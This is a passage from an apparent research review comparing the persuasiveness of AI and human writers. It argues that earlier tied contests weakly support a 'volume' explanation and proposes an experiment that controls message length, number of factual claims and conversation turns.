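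The contests also differed in subject and in what the researchers told the AI to do. In the UK policy contests, the subject and the instructions both encouraged the AI to use facts. Salvi and colleagues, however, avoided issues that needed data, and Chen and colleagues asked the AI to build rapport. An AI with little reason to use facts might do no better than people even if it wrote far more than they did.

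The ties are therefore fairly weak support for the volume explanation, because these contests changed too many things at once to show that equal length was the reason for the ties. An easy AI win at equal length would have counted strongly against that explanation.

### A test with current models

A better test would use the best models of 2026 and vary length directly. Researchers could ask an AI and skilled human writers for messages of 100 and 400 words, on the same side of the same issues. The writers would get a bonus for persuading readers, and they would have a day and a search engine for each message so that slow typing and missing facts didn't hold them back.

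Keeping the AI to a set length would be easier than it was with Constrained AI, because no reader would be waiting for an answer. The researchers could ask for new versions until one had the right number of words. They would have to choose by length alone, since picking the best of several versions would give the AI an extra advantage.

The test would also need to control the number of factual claims. Both sides could write two versions at each length, one with at most two claims and one with many more. Fact-checkers would verify the software's claim counts on human text as well as AI text.

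The volume explanation would be well supported if longer and more factual messages persuaded better, and people and AI tied whenever length and number of facts were equal. If the AI stayed four points ahead of skilled writers who used the same number of words and facts, volume could not explain that lead. If the AI led only when both sides could use as many facts as they liked, its lead would probably come from fitting more facts into the space.

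Single messages can't show what happens in a conversation, so the researchers could add a slow exchange. Each side would send three 100-word messages, a day apart. A human persuader could then answer objections with as much care as the AI, and neither side could win by writing more.

Such an experiment would need many readers, because the remaining differences may be small. A margin of error like the one in the Constrained AI experiment would be as large as the lead that Röttger and colleagues found, and halving it would take about four times as many observations. But reading a message takes a minute or two instead of 14, and each reader can judge several.

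The comparison would also need many different messages. Bai and colleagues used 50 from each side for each issue, and Röttger and colleagues used 400 from each side. With only a handful, one exceptionally good or bad writer could decide the result, however many people read the messages.
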